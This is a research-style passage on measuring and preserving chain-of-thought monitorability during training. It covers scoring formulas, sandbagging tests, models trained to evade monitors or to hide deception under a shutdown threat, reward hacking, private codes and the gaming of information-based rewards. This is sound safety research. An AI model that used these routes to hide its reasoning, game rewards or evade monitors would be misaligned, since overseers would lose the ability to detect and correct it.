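The true positive rate is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent traces that it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all traces at random scores 0.25.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released OpenAI's code for the score and most of its test sets. In some of the tests, researchers add something to the prompt that might sway the model, such as a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the monitor has to detect its influence in the trace. The model would sometimes have given that answer anyway, so the score needs a correction. If the model gives the hinted answer in a share p₁ of attempts with the hint and p₀ without it, the share of those answers that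 the hint caused is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

and the score becomes

g-mean² = min(1, F / R) × √(T₁ × T₀)

When the hint is present, F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and T₁ is the share of other answers that it does not flag. T₀ is the share of all answers that it does not flag when there is no hint.

For example, a model might choose answer B in 50% of attempts when a hint points to B, and in 10% of attempts otherwise. R is then 0.8. If the monitor flags 60% of the B answers, it gets credit for 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. If it also leaves alone 90% of the other answers given with the hint and 96% of the answers given without it, the score is

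0.75 × √(0.90 × 0.96) ≈ 0.70

### A decline that was only noise

In one of OpenAI's frontier training runs, this score appeared to drop late in training on a test of sandbagging, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so their traces contained no sandbagging for a monitor to detect.

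The error came from how the researchers chose which problems to score. They sampled each problem many times with the incentive and without it, and kept every problem on which the incentive seemed to have any effect. Even an incentive with no effect will appear to work on about half of the problems by chance. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the effect is clear (more than 1.96 standard errors above zero) and calculate the score from the rest. If fewer than 10% of the problems pass, they don't report a score. By that rule, the sandbagging scores were unreliable from about step 600.

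Many things change late in a training run, so a researcher who had compared the original curve with word counts could easily have concluded that the growing use of some word predicted a failure that never happened.

### How monitorability moves during RLVR

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked g-mean² while training two small reasoning models for 800 steps. The reward covered only the answer and the format. They varied the training problems, which came from mathematics, code, science and instruction following (tasks with constraints that a program can check). The gains below are averages over the two models:

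| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably too high. Each is the difference between the starting model's score and the best checkpoint's score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the starting score even if nothing has changed. Xiong and colleagues also kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect, based on only four attempts per problem with the hint. Comparisons between rows are safer, since every row has the same bias.

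Training on instruction following also helped when it came last. Models trained on the other three kinds of problem reached peak scores of 0.54 and 0.42, and 600 more steps on instruction following raised the peaks to 0.64 and 0.57. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with higher monitorability.

The difficulty of the training problems made a large difference. One model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 on medium ones and 0.21 on hard ones. This seems to fit Sullivan and Koller's view that drift is greatest on tasks new to the model. But Xiong and colleagues suggest instead that the model rarely solved the hard problems and so learned little from them.

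They also found that checkpoints with lower next-token entropy usually had higher monitorability. On medical questions, the correlation for one model was −0.82. So if a model's language narrows during training, its traces may be getting easier to monitor, and a departure from the starting point isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Xiong and colleagues warn that tests that use hints could give a false sense of monitorability. Monitorability rose along with the models' attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer back to the reasoning tended to fall. A model could score well by mentioning whatever is in its prompt, even if its reasoning had little to do with its answer.

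In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) built the misconduct into the reward instead of using hints. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured responses that exceeded it. The models kept planning in their traces to stay within the limit, while their responses were up to three times the permitted length. Across three tasks and three models, the trained models exploited the flawed reward in 87% of their responses. The monitor flagged only 18% of these, although training had not penalised the traces. The average g-mean² was 0.13.

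### Three models with known damage

Testing warning signs requires models whose monitorability has clearly fallen for a known reason. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) provide three such models in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They then retrained each one to restore its monitorability, using a method described below.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Damaged model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
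| A length penalty, on science questions | Judged monitorability, out of 4 (3.79 before the damage) | 3.48 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| A reward for evading a monitor, on Python problems | Share of cheating that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Training on documents about monitoring, for a customer-support model | Share of deceptive replies that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Following a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers trained the customer-support model on invented documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects. Later ones described a monitor that reads traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it. The model learned to disguise its traces, even though none of the documents contained a disguised trace.

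Nobody appears to have published keyness, collocation or register measurements for these models, although calculating them would be a quick first test of any proposed warning sign. The set lacks a model whose damage is mainly a private vocabulary, but the copy of OLMo that Liu and colleagues taught to reason in a fixed code could fill that gap.

Grading the traces for quality would have missed much of this kind of damage. In earlier experiments, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics with a checker that accepted any negative number as correct (*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*). The model learned to write plausible working and then give a negative answer. Its traces scored 3.97 out of 4 for legibility but only 2.13 for coverage, the share of the necessary reasoning that a trace contains. When the researchers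 added a reward for satisfying a monitor, coverage rose to 3.27, but the monitor's accuracy at catching the cheat fell further.

### Seven possible warning signs

*OwlSight* (2026) tested a monitor on 11 categories of behaviour before and after rewriting the traces. Removing redundant reasoning lowered the monitor's score (out of 100) from 69.6 to 65.5 with fine-grained categories and from 66.8 to 60.8 with coarse ones. Weakening the telltale cues without changing the meaning lowered it to 63.5 and 56.4. Wording therefore affects a monitor even when the content stays the same, though the effect in this test was modest.

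*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared the model gpt-oss-20b with a version that had more control over its trace. The more controllable version was less monitorable even when nobody asked it to hide anything, and the gap remained when the traces were similar in length. Sample transcripts suggest that the more controllable version completed side tasks without mentioning them.

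The last column below is only about whether each sign predicts that a monitor will fail. "Inference" means the route to failure is plausible but no study described here has tested it.

| Sign and how to measure it | Likely harmless explanation | Route to monitor failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered odd words: keyness against the first checkpoint, with the share of traces containing each word | The words happened to accompany success | The words carry reasoning that only the model can interpret | Inference |
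| Loops: lowest MATTR window and repeated eight-word sequences | The model is stuck, or filler helps it start again | The monitor overlooks a short admission among the repetition | Inference |
| Note form: missing articles and subjects, compared with human notes | A length penalty, or imitation of human notes | The notes omit who did what | Weak. Shortened traces lowered the score in *OwlSight*, but not through note form alone |
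| Language mixing: share of words in each language, inside and outside loops | Bilingual habits | The monitor can't read one of the languages | Weak, and mostly against. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the monitor read mixed-language traces well |
| Familiar words in new senses: change in collocates, checked by annotators | A change of topic | The monitor reads the word in its ordinary sense | Inference. o3's words for its overseers changed, but nobody measured the effect on a monitor |
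| Safety-relevant words disappear while the behaviour persists: their rate in traces where the output reveals the behaviour | The model describes the behaviour in other words | The trace contains nothing for the monitor to find | Fairly strong, from Google's training run and *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* |
| Traces shorten while ability holds: words per trace, and accuracy with and without a trace | The model wastes fewer words | Reasoning moves out of the trace | Moderate but mixed |

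The evidence on trace length is mixed because studies compare different things. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, longer traces were generally more monitorable. Anwar and colleagues' length penalty cut the average trace from 71 sentences to 24, but lowered its judged monitorability by only about 8%. Xiong and colleagues instead varied the maximum length during training, and the tighter limit gave the better result. Their model averaged 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192.

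Shortening a reasoning trace doesn't always make it harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the working, but it couldn't fill in a missing decision to disable the overtime test.

The disappearance of safety-relevant words is the sign with the best evidence, but it is nearly the same thing as the failure it would predict. The monitor may already be missing cases by the time the words are gone. The vocabulary signs higher in the table might give an earlier warning, but it is unclear whether they predict failure.

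All of these signs also depend on the wording of the text. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one geometry solution in which the model wonders whether it has made an error. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second, which mentioned the coordinates of a point, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Any measure that counts expressions of doubt would count both sentences equally.

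### The missing study

To find out whether a sign predicts failure, researchers would need to measure it during many training runs and see how monitors do later on. One design would train a small open model in four ways:

- with accurate rewards on varied tasks
- with a flawed reward
- with a length penalty
- with a reward for satisfying a monitor

Six random seeds for each would give 24 runs. The researchers would save 20 checkpoints from each run and give every checkpoint the same problems at the same settings. They would measure the signs on half of the problems and the monitor's success on the other half.

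Runs with identical rewards can turn out very differently depending on the seed. In the coding task Yan and Hewitt used, some runs of the gpt-oss models kept writing long traces that included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check. In other runs, the traces shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". For the smaller model, the average g-mean² over three seeds was 0.27, with a spread of 0.27, so a single run could have been misleading.

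Many signs will move at the same time as monitorability without adding any useful information. The researchers could therefore try to predict the monitor's score three checkpoints ahead,

M(t + 3) = a + b·M(t) + c·L(t) + d·A(t) + e·S(t)

where M is the monitor's score, L is average trace length, A is accuracy, S is the sign under test, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They would fit this equation with and without the last term. If the average error in predicting new runs is 0.10 without the sign and 0.07 with it, the sign is worth tracking. If the error stays at 0.10, a developer would do just as well with the scores already to hand. A stricter version would also include accuracy without a trace, since a model that no longer needs its trace might change its wording and omit more at the same time.

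The equation must be tested on new runs that were not used to fit it. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so splitting the 480 checkpoints at random would make the predictions look far more accurate than they are. The hardest test would be to fit the equation on three kinds of training and predict monitoring failure in the fourth. A sign that predicts failure only under a length penalty could be useful only to developers who use one.

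Testing seven signs at three distances ahead gives 21 chances of a lucky result, so the researchers should choose their signs and thresholds on some of the runs and report the results on the others. They should also apply the reporting rule of Guan and colleagues, because a model that stops misbehaving leaves too few cases to score.

The study should also distinguish traces that a monitor can't interpret from traces that lack the information it needs. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's error into two parts. The information gap is how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from its trace, and the elicitation error is how badly it would judge that output even if it could see it. A model reading its own traces has no information gap by definition, so the researchers could have each checkpoint monitor itself and compare the results with an outside monitor's. If the outside monitor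 catches 40% of the cheating and the checkpoint catches 80%, the information is probably in the trace in a form that outsiders can't use. If both catch 40%, the information is more likely to be missing. The checkpoint might also be bad at detecting cheating or fail to report it, so the researchers should first confirm that it can identify cheating in plainly worded traces.

Public checkpoints make a cheap pilot possible. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) tracks both behaviours through the training of OLMo-3, the same model family in which Kou and colleagues counted uses of the word "wait". Measuring the behaviours and the word counts on the same checkpoints would test the method, though one family is not enough to establish a general rule.

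Outsiders can't run the study on frontier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how often a monitor detects misconduct, and how much better monitoring works with the trace than without it. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. If they published the naturalness and detection indicators for every model, outsiders could at least see whether the two tend to fall together.

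### How often the alarm would be false

Even a sign that predicts failure fairly well could produce mostly false alarms, because most checkpoints are not about to fail. Suppose monitorability drops sharply soon after 5% of checkpoints. A drift alarm goes off before 80% of these drops, and also at 10% of the checkpoints that no drop follows. Out of 1,000 checkpoints:

| | Drop follows | No drop follows | Total |
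|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) are real. If drops followed 1% of checkpoints instead of 5%, 8 of 107 alarms (7%) would be real.

Requiring two different signs to agree would help if their errors were independent. With the original 5% and two signs of equal quality, there would be about 32 real alarms and 9.5 false ones, but the developer would miss 18 of the 50 drops instead of 10. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because one batch of looping traces could set off alarms for odd words, repetition and foreign scripts at once.

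A 30% chance of a real problem is too low to justify abandoning a training run, but high enough to justify running the full set of monitor tests on the flagged checkpoint. The developer would test 135 checkpoints instead of 1,000 and still examine 40 of the 50 that come before a drop. If the tests took little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, drift measures would be useful only if they gave an earlier warning or covered kinds of misconduct that the tests leave out.

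### Training against a warning sign

Adding a measure of drift to the reward can make monitoring harder. A penalty for "marinade" would almost certainly remove the word, but not the model's reason for using it. If a coding model writes "marinade it" to mean disabling a test, it could avoid the penalty and earn the same reward for its work by writing "tidy it" with the same meaning. The keyness score would return to normal, but the trace would now contain an ordinary phrase in place of one that looked suspicious.

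*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an experiment by McCarthy and colleagues in which penalising particular strings in the trace led models to encode their reasoning. A penalty on repetition, foreign scripts or missing articles would have the same weakness, because each of these measures describes the wording, and a model can usually find other wording that serves the same purpose.

A small amount of accidental pressure on the traces may do little harm. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability in models whose graders had seen the traces by mistake, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure and aims not to grade traces. Rejecting a training recipe because its traces look strange also selects for normal-looking traces, but much more weakly than a reward applied at every step.

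### Rewarding traces that predict the output

The method that Anwar and colleagues used to repair their damaged models rewards the connection between a trace and its output, and leaves the choice of words open. It uses conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the trace Z reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals. Their earlier work proves that some such information is necessary before a trace can help a monitor. For a property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats, the best possible monitor's gain in accuracy from reading the trace is at most

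√( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )

If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, reading it can raise any monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers sample several attempts at a problem and compare how probable each output is after its own trace with how probable it is after all the traces in the group:

reward = (1 / length of output) · [ ln π(o | x, z) − ln( average of π(o | x, z_k) ) ]

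Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four traces contained only "Write the code carefully", the program would be equally probable after each and the reward would be zero.

This approach avoids some of the problems of training against a warning sign, because the reward involves no list of forbidden words and no particular monitor for the model to fool. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the researchers also stopped rewarding improvements among the most informative quarter of traces, so that training would concentrate on the rest. A further penalty limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given trace. For example, if the model used to reformat code after writing "tidy it", it would be penalized for disabling a test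 after writing the same words.

The Python model shows how much the constraint matters. The last column multiplies the average rates in the two columns before it:

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass all tests | Cheating caught | Innocent programs left alone | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 97.1% | 0.01 |
| Retrained to write longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 97.0% | 0.04 |
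| Retrained on mutual information, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 96.1% | 0.36 |
| Retrained on mutual information, without it | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 79.9% | 0.44 |

The traces in the second and third rows were almost the same length, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the constraint gave the highest g-mean², but far fewer working programs. It would also give an overseer much more to check. Out of 1,000 programs written without the constraint, the monitor would catch about 58 that cheat and wrongly flag about 180. With the constraint, it would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 29.

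Much of the benefit came from a change in behaviour. The researchers combined traces from one version of the model with outputs from another and found that the retrained model did better mainly because it wrote traces that the damaged model would already have turned into correct code. This helps the user, but it isn't the same as making the model's cheating visible in its traces. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

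Rewarding mutual information does not by itself discourage private codes. The earlier study by Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for solving equations while making a monitor predict that it would get them wrong. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out of its trace. With that reward added, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs and wrote out its working. In three runs it partly fooled the monitor, for instance by including mistakes that it then ignored. In the remaining run it developed a code that the monitor couldn't read. That run had the highest mutual information, because the model was scoring its own traces. Its answers were mostly wrong, so the code was not yet much use.

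The constraint in the later study discourages new codes, but it measures change from the model's starting point. If "marinade" already meant disabling a test before this training began, the constraint would tend to preserve that meaning, and the reward would reinforce the word because it predicts the output so well. This is an inference from how the method works, since none of the three damaged models had such a private vocabulary. Scoring the traces with a different model, as Anwar and colleagues suggest, might prevent this problem, though they expect it to make estimation harder.

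A model that is told about the reward might also exploit it. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information (MI) rose by about a quarter. A judge found deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of the traces, including one in which the model wrote that a matching answer "yields high MI".

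Mutual information also becomes less useful as a warning sign once it is part of the reward. While the Python model in the earlier study was training to satisfy a monitor, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers added mutual information to the reward, the correlation dropped to 0.19. The drop may be harmless, because both measures stayed high and had less room to vary together. But a developer could no longer assume that high mutual information meant the monitor was working.

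The method is also limited to properties of the output. A model's suspicion that it is being tested, like o3's reasoning about "watchers", may not affect its final output, in which case the reward does not encourage the model to write the suspicion down. A developer who trains on mutual information should therefore evaluate the result with monitors, misconduct tests and drift measures that were not used in training.
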